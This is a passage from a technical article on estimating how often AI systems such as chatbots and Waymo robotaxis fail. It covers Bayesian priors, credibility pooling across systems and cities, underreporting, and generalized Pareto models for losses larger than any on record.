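The posterior mean is therefore (a + k)/(b + n). The prior works like an earlier record of a failures in b units, and updating adds the new record to it. For example, an insurer who expected about one bodily-injury claim per 10 million miles might choose a = 1 and b = 10 million miles. After two claims in 25.3 million miles, the posterior has a shape of 3 and a rate of 35.3 million miles. Its mean is 0.085 claims per million miles, and its 95% interval is 0.018 to 0.205. The top of that interval is about twelve times the bottom, compared with thirty times without the prior. The extra precision comes entirely from the prior, which might be based on expert judgement or on other systems' records.

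With no failures, the choice of prior can matter more than the data. Suppose two analysts both expect a new chatbot to fail once per million conversations on average. The cautious analyst chooses a = 1 and b = 1 million, which makes rates near one per million quite likely. The confident analyst believes the chatbot is probably almost flawless but may have a bad defect, and chooses a = 0.1 and b = 0.1 million. Under this second prior, the rate has a 50% chance of being below 6 per billion and a 17% chance of exceeding one per million. Both views are reasonable for new software. The table gives their estimates, in failures per million conversations, after 10 million conversations.

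| | Cautious analyst | Confident analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before any data | 1 | 1 |
| Mean after no failures | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| 95% upper bound after no failures | 0.27 | 0.057 |
| Mean after one failure | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Mean after ten failures | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After 10 million clean conversations, the two estimates differ by a factor of nine, and more clean conversations won't reduce that factor. When k is zero and n is much larger than b, the posterior mean is roughly a/n, so the ratio of the estimates stays close to the ratio of the two values of a, which is ten. A single failure reduces the difference to a factor of 1.7.

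### Why testing alone can't establish very low rates

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft software long before robotaxis. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take over a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

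Developers fix bugs as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether the improvement could be extrapolated. In an experiment they cite, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

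Bayesian methods can't avoid the problem unless the analyst starts with strong beliefs. Take a gamma prior with a = 1 and b close to zero, which expresses almost no knowledge of the rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a million more, the analyst would need a million failure-free hours, or a prior equivalent to nearly that many. With a = 1 and a test of 1,000 hours, b would have to be 999,000.

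The best-known calculation of this kind for AI comes from a 2016 report on self-driving cars by RAND, an American research institute. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death before we could be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016). For injuries, which RAND estimates at 77 per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would have been enough.

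Waymo's fleet was within 4 million miles of RAND's figure at the end of June 2026 and, at its recent pace, would have passed it about a week later. Passing it alone wouldn't show that Waymo's fatality rate is below the human average, because the figure assumes no deaths. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury category and says it hasn't driven enough to report them separately. With no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national average for human drivers. One death would raise the bound to 1.75, and two would raise it to 2.3. The national average also includes freeway driving, while Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets.

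Large fleets can now drive distances that looked impossible in 2016. But the public shares the road with the cars while the evidence accumulates, so the evidence comes too late for a regulator who has to decide before deployment.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that calculations like RAND's ignore what engineers know before a car reaches the road. A company may have good reasons to expect its design to be safe, but those reasons are hard to turn into a prior, because a complete prior specifies far more than anyone knows. The cautious and confident analysts, for example, had priors with the same average but different shapes.

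Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some engineering goal. The analyst then uses the prior that fits this belief and gives the most pessimistic conclusion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) earlier took a similar approach to a single expert's claim in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

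Suppose the analyst wants to show that the rate is no higher than p, and believes with probability θ that it is no higher than a stricter goal ε. If there are no failures, the most pessimistic prior puts θ exactly at ε, where a good system gets the least credit for a clean record, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a bad system is most likely to have one. After n clean miles, the odds that the rate is at or below p are

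[θ / (1 − θ)] × exp(n(p − ε))

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be a tenth of that. The number of miles without a death needed for a 95% probability that the fleet is no worse than human drivers depends heavily on θ.

| Prior confidence in the goal (θ) | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

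When θ is 50%, the method requires more miles than RAND did. The prior reduces the testing needed only when θ exceeds about 56%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that conservative Bayesian inference could make the testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high.

The main weakness is that θ is hard to justify. If an analyst assumes 90% where 50% was warranted, then after 76 million clean miles the probability that the fleet meets the human standard is 68%, not 95%. A developer's track record could in principle support a high θ. If ten earlier releases had all met the goal, an analyst using a common formula that assumes no prior opinion, (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), would estimate a 92% chance that the next similar release meets it too. But knowing that those ten met the goal would have required testing each of them over enormous distances. In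 practice, θ therefore depends largely on expert judgement about the design.

The method can also give very pessimistic results after a failure. With θ at 90% and 275 million clean miles, the probability that the fleet meets the human standard is above 99%. After one fatal crash, the most pessimistic prior is one in which a good system is almost perfect, because such a system would hardly ever have had the crash. The analyst has to limit this by stating the lowest believable rate. The probability drops to 62% with a floor of one death per 10 billion miles and to 14% with a floor of one per 100 billion, and few people could defend one of those floors over the other.

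### Clusters and model updates

These formulas all assume that failures are independent, but AI failures often aren't. Every copy of a chatbot has the same flaws, so when a harmful prompt spreads on social media, many conversations can go wrong in one afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by adding a second unknown to conservative Bayesian inference, the probability that a run fails given that the previous one failed. If that probability is 80%, failures come in bursts of five on average.

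If failures come in bursts of five, a clean record is weaker evidence of a low failure rate. The same overall rate then produces a fifth as many separate events, so the probability of seeing none is exp(−λn/5), and the upper bound rises from 3/n to 15/n. The company with the one-in-a-billion claim would need 15 billion clean conversations. Bursts also widen the interval around a count. Ten independent failures give an expected count between 4.8 and 18.4, but if they came as two bursts of exactly five, the analyst has seen only two independent events, and the range is 1.2 to 36.

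When the bursts aren't visible, dividing the count by the ratio of its variance to its mean roughly corrects for them. For AIID's quarterly entries, that ratio was nearly four, so the 466 entries added over the year carry about as much information as 120 independent ones. The ratio is quite uncertain because it is based on only four quarters.

Model updates also reduce the evidence, because the old exposure came from a system that no longer exists. Jang treats each release of self-driving software as a sudden change in risk, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only if they were driven on the same version of the software. Waymo combines all releases in most of its analyses, on the grounds that splitting the miles would leave too few for each comparison. Combining them is fair for measuring the fleet's overall effect on safety,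 but it provides less evidence about the software on the road today.

Suppose, generously, that Waymo's current software had driven all 51 million miles from April to June 2026. With no new serious-injury crashes, the one-sided upper bound on their rate would be 0.059 per million miles, about twice the 0.029 from the full record but still well below the human rate. With no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average. Discarding the miles driven before an update therefore matters little when the comparison is easy, but a great deal when the failures are very rare.

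Analysts can compromise by giving old exposure partial weight. Suppose a chatbot has had no failures in 3 billion conversations on an old model and 200 million on a new one.

| Weight on old conversations | Effective conversations | Upper bound per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 billion | 0.94 |
| 50% | 1.7 billion | 1.8 |
| 0% | 200 million | 15 |

The company can support its claim only by giving the old model's record nearly full weight, and it can't determine from a clean record whether that is justified.

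It is more informative to ask what the update might have broken. If there is a 1% chance that it introduced a flaw causing one failure per million conversations, the flaw adds 10 per billion to the expected failure rate, ten times what the company claims. Three million clean conversations on the new model would cut this to about 0.5 per billion, because a flaw that frequent would probably have appeared by then. Rarer flaws are harder to detect. After the same 3 million conversations, a flaw that causes about one failure in 3 million would add the most to the expected rate, 1.2 per billion at the same 1% chance. A modest amount of new use can therefore rule out the worst regressions, provided that the company is right about the 1%.

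## How does credibility pooling borrow from other systems' records?

A chatbot with no failures in half a million sessions may be very safe or merely lucky, and we can't tell which from its own record. Records from similar chatbots help because they show which failure rates are normal and how much they vary. Insurers face the same problem when a small firm has had no accidents. They use credibility theory, which averages the firm's own claim rate with the mean for similar firms, giving the firm's own rate more weight as its exposure grows.

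### Deriving the weight

An older method, limited fluctuation credibility, gives a record full weight only once it contains enough claims. Full weight takes 1,537 claims under the formula in *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, if the count should fall within 5% of its expected value 95% of the time. A system with three incidents would get a weight of 4% (the square root of 3/1,537), no matter how closely the other systems resembled it.

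In 1967, the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann considered every estimate of the form a + b × own recorded rate and chose the a and b that minimize the expected squared error. These values depend on the group mean μ, the variance B of true failure rates between systems, and the variance V of one system's recorded rate around its true rate over one unit of exposure.

1. For any b, the best a is (1 − b) × μ, which makes the estimate right on average. Writing Z for b, the estimate is Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group mean.
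2. The own rate misses the true rate by chance, with variance V/w after w units of exposure. The group mean misses it because systems differ, with variance B. These errors are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is Z² × V/w + (1 − Z)² × B.
3. The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to Z is zero, which happens when Z × V/w = (1 − Z) × B. Solving for Z gives

Z = w / (w + K), where K = V / B

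Dean (2005), in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, derives the same formula by weighting each of the two estimates by the reciprocal of its variance. Bühlmann's original model assumed equal exposure in every period. In 1970, he and Straub extended it to varying exposure, assuming that the true rate stays constant and the variance of the recorded rate is inversely proportional to exposure.

K is the exposure at which a system's own record and the group mean get equal weight. K is large when records are noisy or the systems are similar.

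Suppose a group of chatbots averages 5 failures per million sessions, and their true rates have a variance of 4. If failures follow a Poisson distribution, V equals the mean rate, 5, so K is 5/4 = 1.25 million sessions. For a chatbot with no failures in 0.5 million sessions, Z is 0.5/(0.5 + 1.25) = 0.29, and the estimated rate is 0.29 × 0 + 0.71 × 5 = 3.6 per million.

| Sessions without a failure | Z | Estimated failures per million |
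|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 million | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| 1.25 million | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 5 million | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 20 million | 0.94 | 0.29 |

At half a million sessions, the expected squared error is 10 for the chatbot's own rate, 4 for the group mean and 2.9 for the weighted average.

The gamma prior described earlier, with shape a and rate b, gives the same answer. Its variance is a/b², so a mean of 5 and a variance of 4 require a = 6.25 and b = 1.25 million sessions. With no failures in 0.5 million sessions, the posterior mean is 6.25/1.75, or 3.6 again. In general, the posterior mean (a + k)/(b + n) equals Z × k/n + (1 − Z) × a/b with Z = n/(n + b), so K is b. The gamma version also gives a 95% interval, here 1.3 to 6.9 per million. Bühlmann's version gives no interval, but it doesn't require the analyst to know the shape of any distribution.

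### Estimating the two variances

In practice, the analyst has to estimate V and B from the records. Let x be a system's rate in one period and w its exposure in that period. The estimate of V measures how much each system's rate moves from period to period:

V = sum of w × (x − system's mean)² / sum over systems of (periods − 1)

B is harder to estimate, because the systems' recorded rates would differ by chance even if their true rates were identical. The formula therefore subtracts the spread that chance would produce. With r systems, W for a system's total exposure and T for everyone's,

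B = [sum of W × (system's mean − group mean)² − (r − 1) × V] / [T − (sum of W²)/T]

Dean gives a small example with two contractors' pickup trucks. Contractor A made seven claims in seven truck-years, and contractor B made three in nine. The formulas give V = 0.37 and B = 0.18, so K is 2.1 truck-years and the weights are 0.77 for contractor A and 0.81 for contractor B.

Serious AI failures are so rare that most periods contain none, which leaves little variation for estimating V. The usual shortcut is to assume a Poisson distribution and set V equal to the group mean. For the trucks, this raises V to 0.63 and lowers the weights to 0.62 and 0.67.

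The shortcut gives too much weight to a system's own record if its failures are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than a Poisson model predicts. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed 479 times that self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. After adjusting for mileage and trend, the monthly counts varied 1.09 times as much as predicted for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. If the chatbots' failures varied three times as much as predicted, K would triple to 3.75 million sessions. The chatbot with no failures would then get a weight of 0.12 and an estimate of 4.4.

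### Waymo's crashes in four cities

Jang applied credibility pooling to 648 crashes that Waymo's cars had in autonomous mode between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The crash data come from the federal reporting scheme, which includes very minor crashes. The earlier study of Waymo found 0.43 insurance claims per million miles, less than a tenth of the crash rate, so an insurer couldn't use the crash rates directly as claim rates.

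| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million | Z | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Rearranging Z = w/(w + K) gives K = w × (1 − Z)/Z, which is about 56 million miles for every city in the table. This is surprisingly large, because the formula gives more weight to the other cities than to San Francisco's own record, even though San Francisco's rate, based on 254 crashes, has a chance error of only about 6%.

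Poisson variation can't explain this. If V were equal to the mean rate of 5.59, the standard formula would give a between-city variance of 7.8 and a K of 0.72 million miles. Z would then be 0.91 for Austin and at least 0.97 for the other three cities. Here, Jang instead estimated V from how much crash rates varied within each city across software versions and quarters. A K of 56 million implies that V was about 26 times the Poisson value, far above the ratios of 1.1 to 3 that Pan and colleagues found.

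The most likely cause of the excess is how the analysis assigned miles to software versions. The crash reports contain three version labels, and one accounts for about 99% of the crashes. Waymo doesn't publish mileage by version, and Jang doesn't say how the miles were divided. If the analysis assigned the two rare versions far more miles than they drove, their crash rates would look close to zero and the variance within each city would be very large. For example, assigning each city's full mileage to all three versions would produce a K of about 65 million miles, which would explain most of the excess.

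### Miles by city

How the miles are divided between cities also affects the result. Jang used each city's share of all the driverless miles Waymo had driven by December 2025. Those shares include earlier years, when Phoenix accounted for a larger share of the fleet's driving. Austin was growing fast, and Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026) reports that the service area there grew from 40 to 130 square miles in about a year.

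Mileage totals from different dates allow a better split of the miles by city. EVMagz gives Waymo's totals for each city through June 2025, and Waymo has published them through December 2025 and June 2026. Adding the growth from July to December to two-thirds of the growth from January to June approximates each city's miles from July 2025 to April 2026. The table keeps the overall total at 116 million and changes only each city's share.

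| City | Revised miles (millions) | Revised rate per million | Rate with Jang's miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.6 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 32.3 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Los Angeles | 34.9 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 12.3 | 6.0 | 10.2 |

Austin no longer stands out, and the estimated between-city variance falls by about four-fifths. With Poisson variation, K becomes 3.8 million miles, and Z is 0.76 for Austin and about 0.9 elsewhere. The total mileage was probably too low as well, since the four cities seem to have logged about 136 million miles from July to April alone. A higher total would lower all the rates by the same proportion.

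### The gain over a single rate

Jang also built a hierarchical model, which estimates the group's distribution and each member's rate together. It treats the logarithm of the crash rate as the sum of a baseline, the effects of road and weather conditions, and separate adjustments for the city, the software version and the combination of the two. The model estimates from the data how large the adjustments tend to be and shrinks those based on little evidence towards zero.

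To test the hierarchical model, Jang left out one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the other three. The score is the log of the probability that a model gave to the actual count, so higher is better. A model that gave every city the same rate scored −133.2 in total, and the hierarchical model scored −28.2. The losing model pools all the data, although Jang describes it as "no pooling", and a model with no pooling couldn't predict a new city at all.

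Phoenix accounts for most of the difference. The other cities' combined rate predicts about 345 crashes there, and Phoenix had 134. With the revised miles, the same calculation predicts about 198, and the total score for the single rate improves from −133 to about −39. No mixture of Poisson distributions, including the hierarchical model, could score above −14 on these four counts. The gain from partial pooling would therefore be at most 25 points instead of 105. That gain would come largely from realistic margins of error, because the model's only information about the left-out city is its road conditions and weather.

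### The learned similarity measure

The basic hierarchical model treats all cities as equally related after adjusting for roads and weather. Jang tried to improve on this by training a small neural network on street maps, census data and human crash records from 5,239 areas in seven cities. The network scores the similarity of each pair of cities, such as 0.91 for Phoenix and Austin or 0.87 for San Francisco and Boston, and the model borrows more between cities with higher scores.

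In the leave-one-out test, this version scored −30.2, slightly worse than the model without similarity scores. The ranking changed between runs, so four cities are too few to say which is better. Jang then simulated more cities with 40 crashes each. With about twelve cities, a single test had an 80% chance of favouring the learned measure over a simpler one based on raw road and weather data. But the simulation assumed that crash rates follow the learned similarities. If they follow them only loosely, reaching that 80% chance would take more cities, and if they don't follow them at all, adding cities wouldn't help.

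### Why the new-city predictions are too low

Jang used the model to predict crash rates in three cities before any local driving. The median predictions were 0.68 per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston. All three are well below 2.9, the lowest rate in the four observed cities, even though Boston is very similar in the model to San Francisco, where the rate is 7.

The formula for new cities includes the baseline, local conditions and the city adjustment, but leaves out the adjustment for the software version. For the version behind 99% of the crashes, that adjustment is 1.81 on the log scale, which multiplies the rate by e^1.81, or about 6.1. Including it gives roughly 4.2 for Miami, 6.0 for Denver and 7.2 for Boston, all within the observed range.

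The version adjustment is large because it depends on the same doubtful mileage. In the fitted model, the common version's crash rate is 14 to 16 times that of either rare version. If the rare versions had driven about 1% of the miles, in line with their share of crashes, the three rates would be similar and leaving out the adjustment would make little difference.

The omission also makes the intervals too wide. The data constrain the sum of the baseline and the version adjustment fairly well, but not the split between them, so the baseline alone is very uncertain, and Miami's interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3. The error also affects how the model responds to new data. Jang presents three crashes in a city's first million miles as a bad result that should raise the estimate, but the four observed cities averaged 5.6. An insurer who relied on these predictions would expect about a sixth as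 many crashes as the existing cities' records suggest.

### Systems that aren't exchangeable

Bühlmann's formula assumes exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the records, the analyst has no reason to expect one system to be safer than another. Suppose that half the chatbots in a group are general assistants averaging 2 failures per million sessions and the other half are companion apps averaging 8, with a variance of 1 within each type. The whole group then has a mean of 5 and a variance of 10. If a companion app has no failures in half a million sessions, the analyst would estimate its rate at 2.5 by pooling it with the whole group, but at 7.5 by pooling it only with other companion apps.

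The remedy is to let the group mean depend on what the analyst knows about each system. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) does this for about a hundred models of hard disk whose failure rates differ more than tenfold. It estimates each model's expected rate from its manufacturer, capacity and year of introduction, and from whether it contains helium, then adjusts that rate using the model's own record. This method predicted failures in later years far better than a single rate for all disks. For chatbots, useful features might include the type of product and the age of its users.

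If the analyst doesn't know which features are relevant, they can look for groups in the data. But sorting systems by their own incident rates and then pooling within each group counts chance twice. A system that had few incidents by luck is put in a low-rate group, and its estimate is then pulled toward that group's low mean. *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies* (2025) reduces this problem in medical trials by averaging over many possible groupings.

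Systems can also differ in how well their past predicts their future, in which case a single K is wrong. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, tested the standard method on ten years of results from 96 American commercial motor insurers. A single K gave a typical small insurer's record a weight of 0.16, while a K estimated from small insurers alone gave it 0.85. In the two years held back for testing, differences between small insurers were about four times as large as the standard method had predicted. Large insurers also dominated the group mean, which overstated the losses of most smaller ones.

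Morris let the weight depend on size and estimated it together with the other parameters, which reduced prediction error by 25% (90% interval 7% to 42%). In another line of insurance, all the methods performed about equally well. The more flexible method also needs a lot of data, and few kinds of AI system have 96 comparable operators with ten years of records.

### Too few groups

The estimate of between-system variance is an average over systems, so more exposure for the same few systems does little to improve it. In the chatbot example, where the true variance is 4, an analyst with data from four chatbots with half a million sessions each would get an estimate of zero or below nearly half the time. With fifty chatbots, this would still happen about one time in ten.

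Dean recommends treating a negative estimate of the variance between systems as zero, which makes the credibility weight Z zero and gives every system the group mean. This is a reasonable description of the data, which contain no evidence that the systems differ, but it is dangerous to draw conclusions about safety from it, because the one bad system in a small group would look average.

Waymo's injury crashes show how uncertain the weight can be. Waymo's rates and mileage to June 2026 imply 52 such crashes in Phoenix, 55 in San Francisco, 58 in Los Angeles, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. Assuming Poisson variation, the standard formulas give a K of about 89 million miles and a weight of 0.51 on Phoenix's own record. But if all five cities had the same true rate, differences at least this large would appear about 18% of the time, so the data are also consistent with a weight of zero.

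With few groups, the analyst can base a prior for the between-system variance on how much similar systems have differed elsewhere. The choice of prior can matter a great deal, so the analyst can also report results for several. Jang first tried a common default prior for the variation between cities and versions, and the predictions for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude. A narrower prior gave more usable intervals.

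### Model updates

Bühlmann and Straub assume that each system's true rate stays constant. Dean warns that this assumption is easily violated even in ordinary insurance, for example when a young driver gains experience. It can also fail for AI systems, because a developer can change a system's failure rate overnight.

Morris estimated from the data how quickly old experience loses its value. Each year counted for about 60% as much as the year after it for small insurers, 84% for medium-sized insurers, and 13% for large ones, whose latest results were informative enough to make older ones almost redundant. The method could be applied to AI if enough systems had several periods of data, but these rates can't be transferred.

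For software, it makes more sense to discount by update than by year. Suppose each update changes the failure rate by a random amount with variance D. The old record then predicts the new rate with variance V/w + D, so it is worth

V / (V/w + D)

units of exposure on the new version. With V = 5 and D = 1, 100 million sessions on the old version are worth 4.8 million on the new one, and no amount of old exposure can be worth more than 5 million. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each software change as a repair and comparing failures before and after it. Over many updates, such comparisons would provide an estimate of D. They require developers to record failures and exposure separately for each version, which is exactly what the public data on Waymo lack.

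### Failures shared through a common model

Many AI products are built on the same few underlying models. A flaw in one model may affect every product that uses it, so those products' records aren't independent. Records from twenty chatbots built on one model can look like twenty pieces of evidence about chatbots in general, but they cover only one underlying model.

Pooling systems that share an underlying model makes the variance between systems look too small. Suppose failure rates average 5 per million sessions and have a true variance of 4, of which 3 comes from the underlying model and 1 from what each company builds on top. An analyst who studies twenty chatbots on the same model will see only the variance of 1 and conclude that K, the number of sessions at which a system's own record gets half the weight, is 5 million instead of 1.25 million. If a chatbot on a different model has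 five failures in half a million sessions, a rate of 10 per million, the analyst gives that record a weight of 0.09 and estimates a rate of 5.5 per million. The correct weight is 0.29, which gives an estimate of 6.4, so the analyst discounts an early warning too heavily.

A hierarchical model can account for chatbots that share an underlying model by adding a level. Chatbots then vary around the mean for their underlying model, and those means vary around an overall mean. The extra level requires records from several underlying models, and there may be only a handful in wide use. Even with those records, pooling estimates only the average rate and not how many products would fail on the same day, which matters to an insurer that covers many of them.

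### Infinite variance

The formula for Z requires a finite variance. Failure counts usually meet this requirement, but the money lost in each failure may not. If losses have a heavy enough tail, V is infinite and the correct weight on any system's own average loss is zero, however long its record. The analyst might not notice, because the variance calculated from any recorded set of losses is finite.

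Among the AI Incident Database losses discussed earlier, adding the $75 million scam network to the five individual losses multiplies their variance by roughly 5,000. If the between-system variance stayed the same, that one entry would also raise K roughly 5,000-fold.

The simplest remedy is to pool only the number of failures and model their sizes separately. Morris suggests capping or excluding very large losses before pooling, but the analyst then has to add back an allowance for the part above the cap, which may be most of the risk. The analyst can also pool the parameters of the loss distribution instead of the average loss, because the parameters can have a finite variance even when the losses don't. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (2009) does this for rare losses at banks, drawing each bank's frequency and severity parameters from industry-wide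 distributions.

### Reporting that differs between firms

Suppose two firms' chatbots both fail five times per million sessions, but 80% of one firm's failures are recorded and only 20% of the other's. The recorded rates are 4 and 1 per million. With 20 million sessions each, pooling gives each firm's own record a weight close to one. It therefore preserves nearly all of the fourfold difference, and the firm with the less complete record looks safer.

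If the analyst knows each firm's reporting probability p, they can multiply exposure by p before calculating the weight. If p is 20%, the chatbot with no recorded failures in half a million sessions has an effective exposure of only 100,000 sessions. When the group mean and variance are also corrected for missing reports, the chatbot's Z falls from 0.29 to 0.07 and its estimate rises from 3.6 to 4.6 per million. Its own record gets less weight because a clean record is weaker evidence when few failures would have been reported.

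The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of p. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) has a similar problem in counting incidents for 20 categories of language-model risk. A classifier assigns incidents to categories, and the analysis corrects each count for incidents the classifier wrongly includes or misses. For harm incidents in 16 of the categories, nobody had measured the share that the classifier finds. The analysis therefore uses a prior for that share, with a mean of about 1% and a 95% range from 0.025% to 3.6%. Within that range, the same observed count could imply totals that differ by a factor of up to about 140.

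Pooling can't reveal a bias that all the records share. If every failure has the same probability p of being recorded, each system's own rate and the group mean are both too low by the factor p, and so is any weighted average of them:

Z × (p × own rate) + (1 − Z) × (p × group mean) = p × [Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group mean]

If only 10% of failures are reported (p = 10%), chatbots that truly average 5 failures per million sessions appear to average 0.5, and the apparent variance between them is 0.04 instead of 4. The credibility constant K rises to 12.5 million sessions, and the chatbot with no recorded failures gets an estimate of 0.48 per million. Adding a thousand more chatbots with the same reporting problem would make the analyst more certain that the average is 0.5, when it is really 5.

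## How can losses larger than any on record be estimated?

Pooling can make estimates of how often failures happen more stable, but it can't show how large the worst losses might be. If one incident in 1,000 exceeds a given loss, the chance that a record of 400 incidents contains none that large is 0.999^400, or about two in three. Insurers and hydrologists handle this problem with peaks-over-threshold estimation. They fit a curve only to losses above a high threshold, then extend it past the largest loss on record. The choice of curve is based on a theorem about extreme values, whose conditions AI incident records only partly meet.

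### The generalized Pareto distribution

In the 1970s, Pickands, and separately Balkema and de Haan, proved that for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves. This family is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). If a loss exceeds the threshold u, the probability that it does so by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

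The scale parameter σ is an amount of money, and doubling it doubles every excess. The shape parameter ξ sets how slowly the probability falls as losses grow. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. When ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. When ξ is positive, very large losses follow a power law with tail exponent α = 1/ξ, so doubling such a loss divides the probability of exceeding it by about 2^α. At ξ = 0.8, for example, α is 1.25 and the probability falls by a factor of about 2.4. *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013) notes that the variance doesn't exist when ξ is above 1/2, and the mean doesn't exist when ξ is above 1.

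*Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) gives the theorem's main condition, which is that the distribution of the rescaled excesses must settle into a fixed shape as the threshold rises. Any such shape must be a GPD. Most continuous distributions that statisticians use meet this condition. A distribution whose tail shrinks as slowly as 1/log(x) doesn't, and counts such as deaths can fail it because they take only whole values. The usual fitting method also assumes that the losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

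Even when the condition holds, the GPD is exact only in the limit, so at any real threshold it is an approximation. The error can be large for lognormal losses, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. If those logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, the tail behaves like a GPD with ξ of about 0.87 near the 90th percentile and about 0.51 near the 99.9th. Further out, ξ keeps falling slowly towards zero. An analyst who fits the GPD at the 90th percentile and extrapolates far beyond it will therefore overstate the largest losses.

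### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold gives the analyst more losses to fit but a worse approximation, a trade-off described in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010). Analysts usually use two plots to help choose the threshold.

The mean-excess plot shows, for each possible threshold v, the average amount by which the losses above v exceed it. If a GPD holds above u and ξ is below 1, that average is

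[σ + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ)

This is a straight line in v, so the analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight. The choice is often unclear. In *Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging*, Jessup, Mailhot and Pigeon (2025) simulated claims with a true threshold of 700, and the plot had plausible bends just under 600, at 700 and at 1,000.

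A stability plot shows how the estimates change as the threshold rises. If a GPD holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a new scale of σ + ξ(v − u), so the estimates of ξ should level off. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) similarly plots the estimated average excess over a large fixed amount against the threshold, using Danish fire losses and medical claims. An extended Pareto model gave fairly stable estimates. Both kinds of plot become erratic at high thresholds, where each point depends on few losses.

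### A worked example

Suppose an analyst has 400 recorded AI losses, of which 40 exceed $1 million. The plots support $1 million as the threshold, and the best fit has σ = $1.5 million and ξ = 0.8. The analyst takes three steps to find the loss that a recorded incident exceeds with probability p.

1. The share of losses above the threshold, ζ, is 40/400 = 0.1.
2. A loss exceeds x if it passes the threshold and then exceeds it by more than x − u, so the probability is ζ × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).
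3. Setting this equal to p and solving for x gives

x = u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1]

For the loss exceeded by one recorded incident in 1,000, p/ζ is 0.01. That loss is 1 + (1.5/0.8) × (0.01^(−0.8) − 1), or about $74 million. The table shows how much this estimate depends on ξ.

| Share of recorded incidents exceeding the loss | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $7.5 million | $11 million | $17 million |
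| 1 in 1,000 | $28 million | $74 million | $216 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $93 million | $470 million | $2.7 billion |
| Average excess over $1 million | $3 million | $7.5 million | Infinite |

The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With 40 losses it is 0.28, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.24 to 1.36. The data are therefore consistent with all three columns of the table. The table slightly exaggerates the spread because it keeps σ fixed, and a fit with a higher ξ would have a lower σ. After adjusting for this, the 1-in-1,000 loss ranges from about $32 million at ξ = 0.5 to $180 million at ξ = 1.1. Raising the threshold to $3 million would leave about 16 losses and increase the standard error to 0.45.

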